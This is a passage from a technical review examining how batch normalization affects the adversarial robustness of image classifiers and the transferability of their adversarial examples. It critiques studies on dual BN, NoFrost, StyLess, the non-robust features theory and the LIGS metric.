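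Awais and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability due to BN disappears with batch statistics, which they take as support for their view that running statistics don't fit adversarial images. They also plotted the difference between running and batch statistics on attacked CIFAR-10 batches and found that the same channels tended to be mismatched in every batch. A later journal version, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization*, keeps this explanation.

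The paper doesn't specify which statistics the network used when the attack was computed. The statistics came from an "adversarially perturbed validation batch", which could mean that the images were crafted first, with running statistics, and the network was switched to batch statistics afterwards. If so, the 69.3% on MNIST is a transfer result. The paper's plot suggests how such a transfer could fail. If the perturbations push a channel the same way in most images, subtracting the batch mean removes the common push. An attacker who knew about the switch would instead raise the channel in some images and lower it in others.

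The size of the gain also points towards a mismatch. The CIFAR-10 network reached 46.7%, compared with 29.0% for Awais and colleagues' unnormalized network and 37.1% for one that used Fixup. Correcting poorly fitting statistics should only make a network with BN about as robust as one without it, though the unnormalized network was probably undertrained. None of this settles which mode they used, but rerunning the attack in both modes with their released code would.

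A shift in the BN statistics can't explain why adversarial images are so damaging, whichever statistics the network uses. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, 16/255, on a normally trained ResNet18. Both shifted the BN statistics by about the same distance, but accuracy was 86.6% under the noise and zero under the attack.

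Awais and colleagues also found that using batch statistics raised accuracy under I-FGSM on CIFAR-10 by a relative 102% after standard training, but by only 30.5% after adversarial training, in which the running statistics also reflect adversarial images. The smaller gain fits their explanation, but adversarial training also raises the starting accuracy, so the same gain in points would be a smaller percentage.

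Even if the gain were real, the method would need large test batches. Awais and colleagues used batches of 128 images, and the accuracy of the network with BN collapsed when the batches were small.

In *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Lo and Patel (2024) take the statistics from a second, frozen network trained on other data. Each image passes through both networks. After each block of the classifier, a layer normalizes the activations and then gives them the mean and standard deviation found in the second network. The PGD attack used gradients through both networks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 31.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.5%. An adversarially trained network reached 51.6% under attack.

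Lo and Patel think the second network's statistics stay fairly clean because the attack concentrates on the classifier. An attacker doesn't have to do that, and five PGD steps are too few to show whether a stronger attack would corrupt both networks' statistics. They also don't test a version in which the second network supplies features but no statistics, so its extra training data may account for some of the gain.

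### Separate layers for clean and adversarial images

Adversarial training raises a different version of the statistics question because it often mixes clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They attacked the networks with 2,000 steps of PGD, targeting a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any misclassification.

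| Training images | Normalization | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | One set of BN layers | 20.9% |
| Mixed | Separate BN layers, adversarial set in use | 38.3% |
| Mixed | Group normalization | 39.0% |
| Adversarial only | One set of BN layers | 39.2% |

Adding clean images to the training data nearly halved robustness, but only if they shared BN layers with the adversarial images. With separate BN layers, often called dual BN, the two kinds of image share convolutions but have their own statistics and affine parameters. Using its clean BN layers, the dual-BN network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than a network trained only on clean images. Lo and Patel also mention AdvProp, a related method that aims to improve ordinary image recognition by adding a BN branch for adversarial images.

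Xie and Yuille explain the result with a two-domain hypothesis, according to which clean and adversarial images come from different distributions and BN struggles to normalize a mixture of them. If half the activations have mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ and the other half $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$, the batch has

$$\mu=\frac{\mu_c+\mu_a}{2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}{2}+\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}{4}$$

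For example, if a batch has equal numbers of clean and adversarial activations, with means of 0 and 2 respectively and variances of 1, the batch mean is 1 and the batch variance is 2. BN then centres the clean activations at −0.71 and the adversarial ones at 0.71, so neither group has the intended zero mean. Xie and Yuille plotted the running statistics of the two sets of BN layers and found large differences, which supports the hypothesis.

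They also found that in a network trained only on adversarial images, the batch means matched the running means by the end of training, but the variances of some channels still differed. Making the two modes agree by training with running statistics for the last 10 of 110 epochs raised accuracy under attack by 3 points, to 42.2%. This was a much smaller gain than the one from Awais and colleagues' switch.

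Xie and Yuille tested how much BN can do by itself by fine-tuning only the BN layers of trained networks. Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network this way on clean images raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. They also took a network trained on clean images and fine-tuned its BN layers on adversarial images, but its accuracy under attack was 0%. BN statistics and affine parameters fitted to adversarial images could not make convolution filters trained on clean images robust.

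### Statistics against affine parameters

Dual BN separates both the statistics and the affine parameters, so its success doesn't show which separation matters. Zhang and colleagues separated one without the other in ResNet18 networks trained on a mix of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The table lists percent accuracy under 10-step PGD, followed by percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Networks with two sets of statistics or affine parameters use the adversarial set.

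| Statistics | Affine parameters | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 49.75 / 7.03 | 29.86 / 0.48 |
| Shared | Separate | 50.99 / 44.63 | 30.89 / 23.43 |
| Separate | Shared | 49.39 / 42.96 | 21.92 / 10.64 |
| Separate | Separate | 51.33 / 46.19 | 31.67 / 23.14 |

Testing with PGD alone would have missed the main result. Under PGD, the network that shares everything seems almost as robust as the others, but its robustness falls close to zero under AutoAttack, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Xie and Yuille had reported that shared BN works well enough with smaller budgets, and cited similar results by others on CIFAR-10. Weaker attacks may partly explain those findings.

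Zhang and colleagues conclude that the affine parameters matter more than the statistics. Their results clearly support this at 16/255, where separate affine parameters do as well as full dual BN and separate statistics recover less than half of the gain under AutoAttack. At 8/255 the two differ by less than two points, and either change alone nearly matches full dual BN.

A further experiment is harder to reconcile with the two-domain hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues swapped the statistics during training, normalizing adversarial images with the statistics of clean ones and clean images with those of adversarial ones. At 16/255, the network had 22.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.51% for the dual BN network, so adversarial images evidently don't need to be normalized with adversarial statistics.

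Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's plot. The statistics in one BN layer depend on everything before it, including the affine parameters of earlier BN layers, and these differ between the two branches. They therefore recomputed the statistics of both kinds of image with the same affine parameters, and the large differences nearly vanished in every layer. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* contains a similar plot with a worse version of the problem, because it compares statistics from two separately trained networks, whose convolution weights differ too.

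The recomputed statistics also allow a direct test of the idea that clean statistics cause vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues kept one trained dual BN network fixed and combined its affine parameters with different statistics. These are the results at 8/255:

| Affine parameters | Statistics | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial images | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Adversarial | Clean images, recomputed | 51.75% | 46.55% |
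| Adversarial | Taken from the clean branch | 17.1% | 9.16% |
| Clean | Clean images | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Clean | Adversarial images, recomputed | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The statistics need to fit the affine parameters, but the kind of image used to estimate the statistics makes no real difference. The clean branch's own statistics fail with the adversarial affine parameters because the activations in that branch have a different scale. In the last row, which bears most directly on Awais and colleagues' explanation, the vulnerable branch uses statistics from adversarial images and its accuracy remains zero. However, these statistics are fixed averages over many images, not the statistics of the batch under attack.

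Statistics and affine parameters are distinct only during training. At test time they merge into a single affine map, so adjusting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can undo any change to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The experiments show which numbers must be learned separately during training to obtain two different maps.

Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training gives a network two conflicting tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, and that the network benefits from having some separate parameters for each. To test this, they gave a network one set of BN layers and two final classification layers. The robust classifier reached 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, well above the fully shared network's 0.48% but below dual BN. They also trained a fully shared network with a penalty for predicting differently on a clean image and its adversarial copy. This raised AutoAttack accuracy to 23.60%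 but lowered clean accuracy from 93.70% to 68.86%. A single set of BN layers with mixed statistics can thus support as much robustness as dual BN, so mixing the statistics doesn't itself prevent robustness. These results come from one architecture on CIFAR-10, and nobody has shown that they hold for Xie and Yuille's much larger ImageNet networks.

### Mixed training without batch normalization

Removing BN layers is another way to avoid any trouble caused by sharing them. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* uses a method called NoFrost, which trains a normalizer-free ResNet on equal parts clean and adversarial images. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, the ResNet50 version reached 74.06% clean accuracy, while a ResNet50 with BN trained on the same mix reached 59.28%. Standard training of the network with BN gave 76.06%.

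The gain in robustness is much less certain. Accuracy under PGD rose from 13.57% to 22.45% (the abstract gives 23.56%), but under AutoAttack it rose only from 6.23% to 9.36%. NoFrost's accuracy was 36.11% under an attack with momentum, far higher than under plain PGD. Momentum normally doesn't weaken an attack that much, so the PGD and momentum figures probably overstate the network's robustness.

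NoFrost's explanation is that BN can't represent two distributions at once. If so, instance normalization should also help, because it normalizes each image separately. In a ResNet26, replacing BN with instance normalization raised clean accuracy from 52.65% to 56.78%, while NoFrost reached 70.13%. Accuracy under PGD was 10.55% with BN, 11.06% with instance normalization and 12.24% with NoFrost. Avoiding a mixture therefore seems to explain only part of NoFrost's gain in clean accuracy, although instance normalization has drawbacks of its own on ImageNet. Normalizer-free networks also differ from ordinary ResNets in how they scale their weights and residual blocks, which could account for some of the rest.

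Switching BN layers is also used outside adversarial training. In *UNIFY*, Tareen and Yuan (2026) trained one network on five datasets, from handwritten digits to colour photographs. The datasets share the convolutions, but each has its own BN layers and final classifier. For ResNet-34, this added 0.61% to the parameter count and replaced five separate networks. Across six architectures and five datasets, the shared network beat the separately trained one in 21 of 30 cases.

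Without separate BN layers, accuracy in the shared ResNet-34 fell from 99.53% to 91.60% on MNIST and from 67.67% to 46.19% on Tiny-ImageNet. The domains here really are different, but UNIFY switches both the statistics and the affine parameters, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

The drop may also have a simpler cause. Tareen and Yuan draw each training batch from a single dataset. If they did so here, the shared network normalized each batch with statistics from one dataset during training, but used running averages over all five datasets once trained. It would then normalize digits with statistics that come mostly from photographs. Evaluating the shared network with batch statistics would show how much this mismatch lowers accuracy. Tareen and Yuan ran no adversarial attacks, so UNIFY supports using separate BN layers in general but provides no evidence in the dispute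 over adversarial images.

### Statistics in the surrogate

For transfer attacks, the choice of statistics matters when the attacker crafts the perturbation, since the target normally stays in test mode. Very few studies seem to have tested this choice directly, and the derivation of the gradient gives reasons to expect either better or worse transfer.

When the surrogate uses batch statistics, its gradient omits any change that would shift a channel equally in all images. A target with running statistics is still sensitive to such shifts, so the attacker could lose useful gradient information. But if the attacker puts the image in a batch with different images at each step, the surrogate's statistics vary a little. The attack would then have to work on many slightly different versions of the surrogate, which often improves transfer.

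An attacker could also craft perturbations through either branch of a network with dual BN. Perturbations crafted on adversarially trained surrogates can transfer far better than those crafted on ordinary ones. In Benz and colleagues' tests, I-FGSM perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet50 with BN fooled five other ImageNet architectures on an average of 97.2% of images, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary one. Because the two branches of a dual BN network share their convolutions, comparing them would show how much of this advantage comes from the BN layers.

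### StyLess

The nearest published experiment changes the statistics of a layer that the attacker adds. Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, insert an instance normalization layer near the start of a trained surrogate. It normalizes each channel of the image and then assigns it a new mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$:

$$\mu'=u\big(\lambda\mu_x+(1-\lambda)\mu_s\big),\qquad \sigma'=v\big(\lambda\sigma_x+(1-\lambda)\sigma_s\big)$$

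The subscript $x$ marks the statistics of the attacked image, and $s$ marks those of another, randomly chosen image. The attack draws $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.2, so the new statistics come mostly from the other image. It draws the factors $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 2, separately for each channel. In image stylization, replacing these statistics changes colours, textures and lighting but keeps the content, so Liang and Xiao call the altered surrogates stylized.

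StyLess requires no training by the attacker. At each step, it creates ten stylized surrogates and discards any that no longer classify the clean image correctly or in the same way as the original surrogate. It adds the gradients of the rest to that of the original surrogate and moves the image along the sign of the total.

With 50 steps and a budget of 16/255, StyLess raised transfer success in nearly every test. The table gives average success rates in percent over six other ImageNet architectures, before and after adding StyLess:

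| Attack | ResNet50 surrogate | WideResNet101 surrogate | DenseNet121 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 70.1 → 87.0 | 66.8 → 82.8 | 74.6 → 95.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 78.3 → 90.9 | 75.5 → 87.2 | 80.7 → 97.8 |
| Best earlier combination | 98.3 → 99.6 | 97.0 → 99.2 | 97.8 → 99.7 |

The last row combines momentum with three kinds of image augmentation, which leaves almost no room for improvement. StyLess raised the success rate of a similar combination from 75.6% to 85.2% on a harder target, Google's commercial image-labelling service.

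Liang and Xiao argue that ordinary attacks rely too much on the surrogate's response to style. Their evidence is that the loss of the original surrogate rises much faster during an attack than the loss of its stylized versions. But an attack usually raises loss most on the network it uses, so the same gap would probably appear if the surrogate were altered in ways unrelated to style.

The ten extra surrogates are a bigger problem for interpreting the gains. StyLess computes 11 gradients per step, while the plain attack computes one, and averaging over varied surrogates tends to improve transfer by itself. Liang and Xiao find that six to ten stylized surrogates work well, but they don't compare them with an equal number of surrogates altered in some other random way.

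With a ResNet50 surrogate, changing only the means barely improved on the plain attack, while changing only the standard deviations raised the success rate by about 5 points. This makes sense because changing a channel's standard deviation rescales its gradient directly, as $\gamma$ does in a BN layer, whereas changing the mean affects the gradient only indirectly, through which later units activate. Reweighting the surrogate's channels can therefore make its gradients transfer better without changing any trained weights.

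This doesn't show that the BN statistics were at fault, because StyLess leaves the surrogate's own BN layers in place and the architectures in the table all use standard BN. If StyLess helped much less on an unnormalized ResNet50, this would suggest that it makes up for a weakness that BN causes, but if it helped just as much, its benefit would be separate from BN.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would take one trained ResNet50 with BN and craft the same attack in four settings, each of which adds one change to the previous one:

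| Surrogate's statistics while crafting | What changes |
|---|---|
| Running statistics | Nothing (the usual attack) |
| Running statistics re-estimated from adversarial images | The constants |
| Batch statistics, held constant in the backward pass | The statistics follow the current batch |
| Batch statistics with the full gradient | The two extra gradient terms appear |

The targets should stay in test mode and include matched networks with and without BN, since similarity between surrogate and target may matter. The attack should use several budgets and two kinds of batch, one in which every image is attacked and one that combines a single attacked image with fresh clean images. With 5,000 test images, the standard error of each success rate is at most 0.7 points. A ResNet50 without normalization should be another surrogate, because Benz and colleagues gained almost 20 points under I-FGSM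 by removing BN from that architecture.

If all four settings transfer about equally well and the unnormalized surrogate does far better, the cause must be the weights that training with BN produces. If one of the other settings closes much of the gap, then a good part of BN's effect on transfer comes from how attackers run the surrogate, and they could avoid that part without training a new network.

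## The explanation by non-robust features

Explaining both claims requires showing how training with BN changes a network's weights. Benz and colleagues propose that training with BN makes the network respond more to non-robust features and less to robust ones. They take this distinction from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because ordinary images contain non-robust features.

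### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ to every image:

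$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but the attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

For example, let each image consist of two numbers, and let the attacker change each by up to 0.5. The first number is $2y$ in 90% of images and $-2y$ in the rest. The second is always $0.1y$. After scaling, the first number has a usefulness of 0.8, and the attacker can reduce this only to 0.55, so the number is a robust feature. The second has a usefulness of 1, but the attacker can reduce this to $-4$, so it is non-robust. A classifier that predicts $y$ from the sign of the second number is always right on clean images and always wrong under attack. One that uses the sign of the first is right 90% of the time in both cases. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy on clean images,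 so it favours the second number.

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images. Some of that accuracy could come from traces of robust features. In a stricter version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that robust features would mislead the network, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

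Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples arise from non-robust features. They also concede that their definitions don't fully match the intuitive idea, since a robust feature combined with a useless one can count as non-robust.

### From the conjecture to lower transfer

If BN shifts a network towards non-robust features, lower white-box robust accuracy follows almost directly. To explain lower transfer as well, Benz and colleagues need the further premise that robust features transfer better than non-robust ones.

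They support the premise with earlier findings that adversarially trained networks are better starting points for learning new tasks, and with their own finding that such networks make better surrogates. The earlier findings concern a different kind of transfer, the reuse of a network's internal representation. A representation could be good for reuse even if the network's adversarial examples didn't fool other networks, so most of the support has to come from their own attack results.

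### Training on one kind of feature

Benz and colleagues tested the conjecture by training ResNet18 networks, with and without BN, on datasets built by the methods of Ilyas and colleagues. The non-robust-only data were the perturbed images with random labels. For the robust-only data, they altered an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a given training image. They then gave the altered image that training image's label.

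On the non-robust-only data, the network without BN stayed at 10% accuracy, chance level for ten classes. The network with BN also stayed there for about 25 epochs and then began to learn. The same delay appeared with different random starts. Benz and colleagues report no such difficulty on the robust-only data.

The name "robust-only" overstates the robustness that such data provides. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a ResNet50 on data of this kind. At a budget of 3/255 it kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on ordinary images. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, whereas an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They conclude that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, because standard training doesn't force a network to process an image the way the adversarially trained network did. Li,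 Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (a different group from the one behind TA-Bench), also found limited robustness under AutoAttack and question whether anyone has extracted robust features from real images. The experiment by Benz and colleagues therefore compares data in which more robust features are available with data in which they are mostly absent.

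Benz and colleagues also built a dataset in which robust and non-robust features point to different labels. They took robust-only images of one class, added a small perturbation towards a neighbouring class, and labelled the images as that neighbouring class. A network can fit these labels either by associating the robust features of the original class with the neighbouring label or by learning the non-robust features of the neighbouring class. Its predictions on ordinary test images show which it has learned, because the two rules give different answers.

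With BN, the share of test images classified by the robust rule rose to about 80% within a few epochs and then fell sharply. The share classified by the non-robust rule rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without BN, the network followed the robust rule throughout and ignored the non-robust patterns. Benz and colleagues conclude that networks learn robust features first, and that BN is crucial for learning non-robust ones. (The order of learning is also their reason for stopping a surrogate's training early.)

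### A preference or a training problem

Chance-level accuracy on non-robust-only data could mean that an unnormalized network does not use non-robust features, or that its training failed from the start. Several pieces of evidence suggest the second explanation.

Networks without BN often fail to train even on ordinary images, as Galloway and colleagues found with deeper VGG networks. Benz and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.01 for this dataset and don't mention tuning the settings for the network without BN. Even the network with BN needed 25 epochs to start improving, so the data are evidently hard to learn from.

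Unnormalized networks also seem to learn many non-robust features from ordinary images. The ResNet50 that Benz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without BN loses more than two thirds of its accuracy under a small $\ell_2$ attack. If non-robust features cause adversarial vulnerability, this network must rely on them heavily. BN therefore can't be essential for learning them in general, though it may be when the network has nothing easier to start from.

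The network used to compute the perturbations also matters. Benz and colleagues used a ResNet50, presumably with BN, since they treat BN as the default. If so, the dataset contains the non-robust features that a network with BN uses. A network without BN might learn better from perturbations computed on another network without BN.

The dataset with conflicting features is better evidence, because the robust patterns make it easy for the network to start learning. The network without BN trained successfully and still did not use the non-robust patterns. But training speed could also explain this result. Once the robust rule fits most of the training labels, the loss is low and the gradients for learning anything else are small. BN may simply let training continue past that point.

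Benz and colleagues write that BN causes the shift by improving optimization, and that explaining the shift is essentially the same problem as explaining why BN helps training. They also tested whether stable training is enough by itself to cause the shift. Skip connections, which also stabilize training, ended up making little difference to the local linearity of the loss, their proxy for feature robustness. Residual networks with Fixup initialization reached about the same clean accuracy as those with BN but had a more linear loss. So BN seems to have an effect that other training aids don't.

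A Fixup network trained on the non-robust-only data would be more informative, but Benz and colleagues report no such run. If it learned as well as the network with BN, the failure at 10% would be an ordinary training problem. If it trained well on everything except non-robust features, BN would have a more specific role in learning them.

The distinction may not matter much to someone deploying a classifier, since a network that relies on fragile patterns is fragile whatever the cause. But it matters for the explanation, because any method that trains networks equally well might have the same side effect.

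### What batch normalization can do with fragile features

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, started from a finished network and asked how much robustness its BN layers could recover. They trained a ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, froze everything except the BN layers, and continued training on adversarial images with a budget of 8/255. The BN layers hold only 0.15% of the parameters. These are the accuracies in percent, with AutoAttack as the attack:

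| What adversarial training could change | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the ordinary network) | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Running statistics | 93.7 | 0.4 |
| Affine parameters | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Running statistics and affine parameters | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| The whole network, from the start | 82.3 | 41.6 |
| Only BN layers, with random frozen filters | 56.7 | 2.0 |

Updating both parts of the BN layers recovered about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training but greatly reduced clean accuracy. The same procedure with random filters recovered almost nothing, so the ordinary filters must contain features from which a moderately robust classifier can be built. Updating only the running statistics failed, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found when they swapped statistics in a trained network.

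Xie and Yuille found that fine-tuning BN layers on ImageNet did not improve robustness, but their perturbation budget was twice as large and their images were much harder to classify.

Walter and colleagues think the BN layers work by turning off fragile channels. Their evidence is that the slope $\gamma/\sigma$ fell by 0.177 on average. The filters before each layer were frozen, so the slopes can be compared with those of the original network. But a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that more slopes are close to zero. Some could have become negative, which reverses a channel instead of turning it off. Setting the slopes of the suspect channels to zero in the original network would test the idea directly.

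The experiment also makes it harder to divide features into robust and non-robust. If reweighting the channels of a fragile network makes it fairly robust, those channels can't respond only to non-robust patterns. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, came to a similar view from a different experiment. They trained networks on perturbed images whose robust features pointed to the wrong class, and tested them on images altered to keep only robust features. A network misled by robust features should score below chance, which is 11.1% for the nine ImageNet classes used, but these networks scored 22% to 24% on test images made with adversarially trained networks.

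Springer and colleagues explain this by entanglement, in which many non-robust features are small pieces of robust ones, as the texture of a dog's nose is a piece of the whole dog. If so, the two kinds of features overlap, and BN might make a network rely on the small pieces where another network would use the larger pattern.

None of this shows that BN caused the fragility, because all of Walter and colleagues' networks had BN. Their result concerns what BN layers can do after training, and an engineer could give an unnormalized network similar adjustable scales and shifts.

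### Evidence from image corruptions

Benz and colleagues also compared the robustness of VGG16 networks with different normalizers to image corruptions. Adversarial training is known to make networks more robust to random noise but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Benz and colleagues infer from this that noise mainly damages non-robust features, while fog and low contrast mainly damage robust ones. Under standard training, the normalized networks were less robust to noise than the network without normalization, but more robust to fog and changes in contrast. Adding normalization thus had the opposite effect to adversarial training, as the conjecture predicts.

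The pattern is suggestive, but Benz and colleagues mention another reading. Noise disturbs fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast change broad areas of the image. The results may show only that normalized networks depend more on fine detail, which is often non-robust but not by definition.

The noise result also doesn't hold everywhere. In Galloway and colleagues' ImageNet tests, BN made VGG16 more robust to noise but less robust to attack. For the explanation to hold, noise would have to damage non-robust features in some networks but not in others, so it is a poor way to detect them.

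### Local input gradient similarity

Robust accuracy depends on how much a network has learned as well as on how fragile its knowledge is. Benz and colleagues wanted to measure the second part alone, which they think of as the ratio of robust to non-robust features. They use local input gradient similarity (LIGS):

$$\mathrm{LIGS}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right]$$

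The small change $\nu$ is usually Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. LIGS is 1 if the gradient always keeps its direction and near 0 if the new direction is unrelated to the old one.

LIGS falls during standard training and stays clearly lower with BN than without it. Benz and colleagues got the same ranking when they replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise or with FGSM and PGD perturbations. Layer, group and instance normalization also lower LIGS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing the network's width, depth, activation function, weight decay, learning rate or optimizer has much smaller effects. Under adversarial training, LIGS stays close to 1 with or without BN.

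They then added LIGS to the training objective to reward a steady gradient. Robust accuracy rose by a large margin and clean accuracy changed little. This is unlikely to be gradient masking, because a straighter loss makes gradient attacks work better. So LIGS does seem to be linked to robustness, but its link to features is much less clear.

For a small $\nu$, the gradient at the changed image is roughly $g+H\nu$, where $g$ is the original gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is then

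$$\cos\theta\approx1-\frac{\lVert (H\nu)_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

where $(H\nu)_\perp$ is the part of $H\nu$ at right angles to $g$. LIGS therefore measures curvature relative to the length of the gradient. Nothing in it refers to which patterns predict the label.

In the example with two numbers, the classifier that uses only the second, non-robust number has a LIGS of exactly 1, the best possible value, although every attack on it succeeds. This is because a linear classifier's loss gradient has the same direction at every input with a given label. LIGS also doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 100 doesn't change its LIGS.

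Similarly, in the experiment on non-robust-only data, LIGS rose while the network with BN was still at chance level, then fell sharply when the network began to learn. Benz and colleagues interpret the rise as the network learning features that are robust but hardly useful. However, Ilyas and colleagues' definitions require a robust feature to be useful, so it is simpler to say that the loss became closer to linear before the network had learned anything.

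Crawford and colleagues made the loss smoother without changing the features. They trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when slightly altered. SAM greatly reduced the number of adversarial examples that worked only on the attacked network. These examples tended to lie in sharp dips of the loss. But the average perturbation needed to change the patterns that several networks shared was 0.013 per pixel value with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. The parallel with LIGS is imperfect, because SAM smooths the loss with respect to the weights and LIGS concerns the image. Still, the result shows that a network can gain robustness from a smoother loss without learning more robust features.

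LIGS is therefore good evidence that BN makes the loss more curved around each image. Treating it as a count of features assumes that the curvature comes from non-robust features, which is part of what Benz and colleagues set out to show.

### The conflict with the original theory

The most serious difficulty comes from the theory that Benz and colleagues build on. Ilyas and colleagues introduced non-robust features partly to explain why adversarial examples transfer. They argue that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools many networks.

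They tested this by training five architectures on images perturbed with a ResNet-50 and relabelled according to a fixed rule. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. If this account is right, a surrogate that relies more on non-robust features should be a better source of transferable attacks, whereas Benz and colleagues' explanation requires it to be a worse one.

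Their own training result adds to the conflict. If an architecture that can't learn from a surrogate's perturbations doesn't use the same features, networks without BN should be almost immune to attacks from networks with BN. They are harder to fool but far from immune. In Galloway and colleagues' test with a very small perturbation budget, examples from a VGG11 with BN lowered the accuracy of a VGG16 without BN by about 10 points, and that of a VGG16 with BN by about 19. The drop without BN is another sign that the network stuck at 10% had a training problem.

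One reply is that networks share some non-robust features and not others. An attack on the surrogate follows whatever raises the surrogate's loss fastest, so what matters is how much of the perturbation goes into shared features. Suppose a linear surrogate has weight $a$ on a shared direction and $b$ on one that no other network uses. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attack changes the surrogate's score by $\epsilon\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ and moves the image along the shared direction by

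$$\epsilon\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

With $a=b=1$, the score changes by $1.41\epsilon$ and the shared movement is $0.71\epsilon$. If BN raises $a$ to 1.5 and $b$ to 3, the score changes by $3.35\epsilon$, but the shared movement falls to $0.45\epsilon$. The surrogate relies more on both directions and is much easier to attack directly, yet its adversarial examples transfer less well. Both claims can therefore be true without contradicting Ilyas and colleagues, provided that BN increases the specific part by a larger factor than the shared part.

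The size of the budget also helps to reconcile the two accounts. A feature that survives a perturbation of 1/255 may not survive one of 16/255. Robust features could therefore improve transfer at a large budget, even though by definition an attacker can't reverse them within the smaller budget used to define them. The average of 0.051 that Crawford and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained network is about 13/255, less than the budget common in transfer tests. An attacker with that common budget can reverse many features that researchers call robust.

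### Whether some non-robust features are specific to one network

Fragile networks can be fragile in different ways. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a case in which a linear and a quadratic model learn from the same data. Small perturbations fool each model, but the ones that fool one don't fool the other.

Real networks show some of this too. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) compared ordinary adversarial perturbations with universal ones, each of which has to work on many images. Universal perturbations from a ResNet-18 transferred much less well than ordinary ones, both to a VGG16 and to another ResNet-18 that differed only in its random initialization. Networks can also share a feature but use it differently. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda et al., 2023) presents evidence that this is why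 one adversarial example can make two networks give different wrong labels.

The best support comes from experiments that vary how robust the surrogate is. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used ResNet50 surrogates adversarially trained with different $\ell_2$ budgets. They ran targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 16/255. Against VGG16, the attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time with the ordinary surrogate, 78.8% with one trained with a budget of 0.1, and 62.4% with a budget of 1.

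Springer and colleagues also perturbed images so that the surrogate's last hidden layer responded as it would to a different image, and checked whether the target's last hidden layer did the same. For VGG16, the average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.333 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.528 with the slightly robust one, and 0.333 with the one trained at a budget of 5. They conclude that ordinary networks share few features, or perhaps only a few very vulnerable ones, while slightly robust networks share features with every target tested. Very robust networks ignore too many of the features that ordinary targets use.

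This fits the idea that the most fragile features are often specific to one network. Transfer in these tests was best at an intermediate level of robustness, so more robust features don't simply transfer better. A network without BN is somewhat more robust than one with it, so removing BN could work like very mild adversarial training. But Springer and colleagues didn't vary BN, so this is only an analogy.

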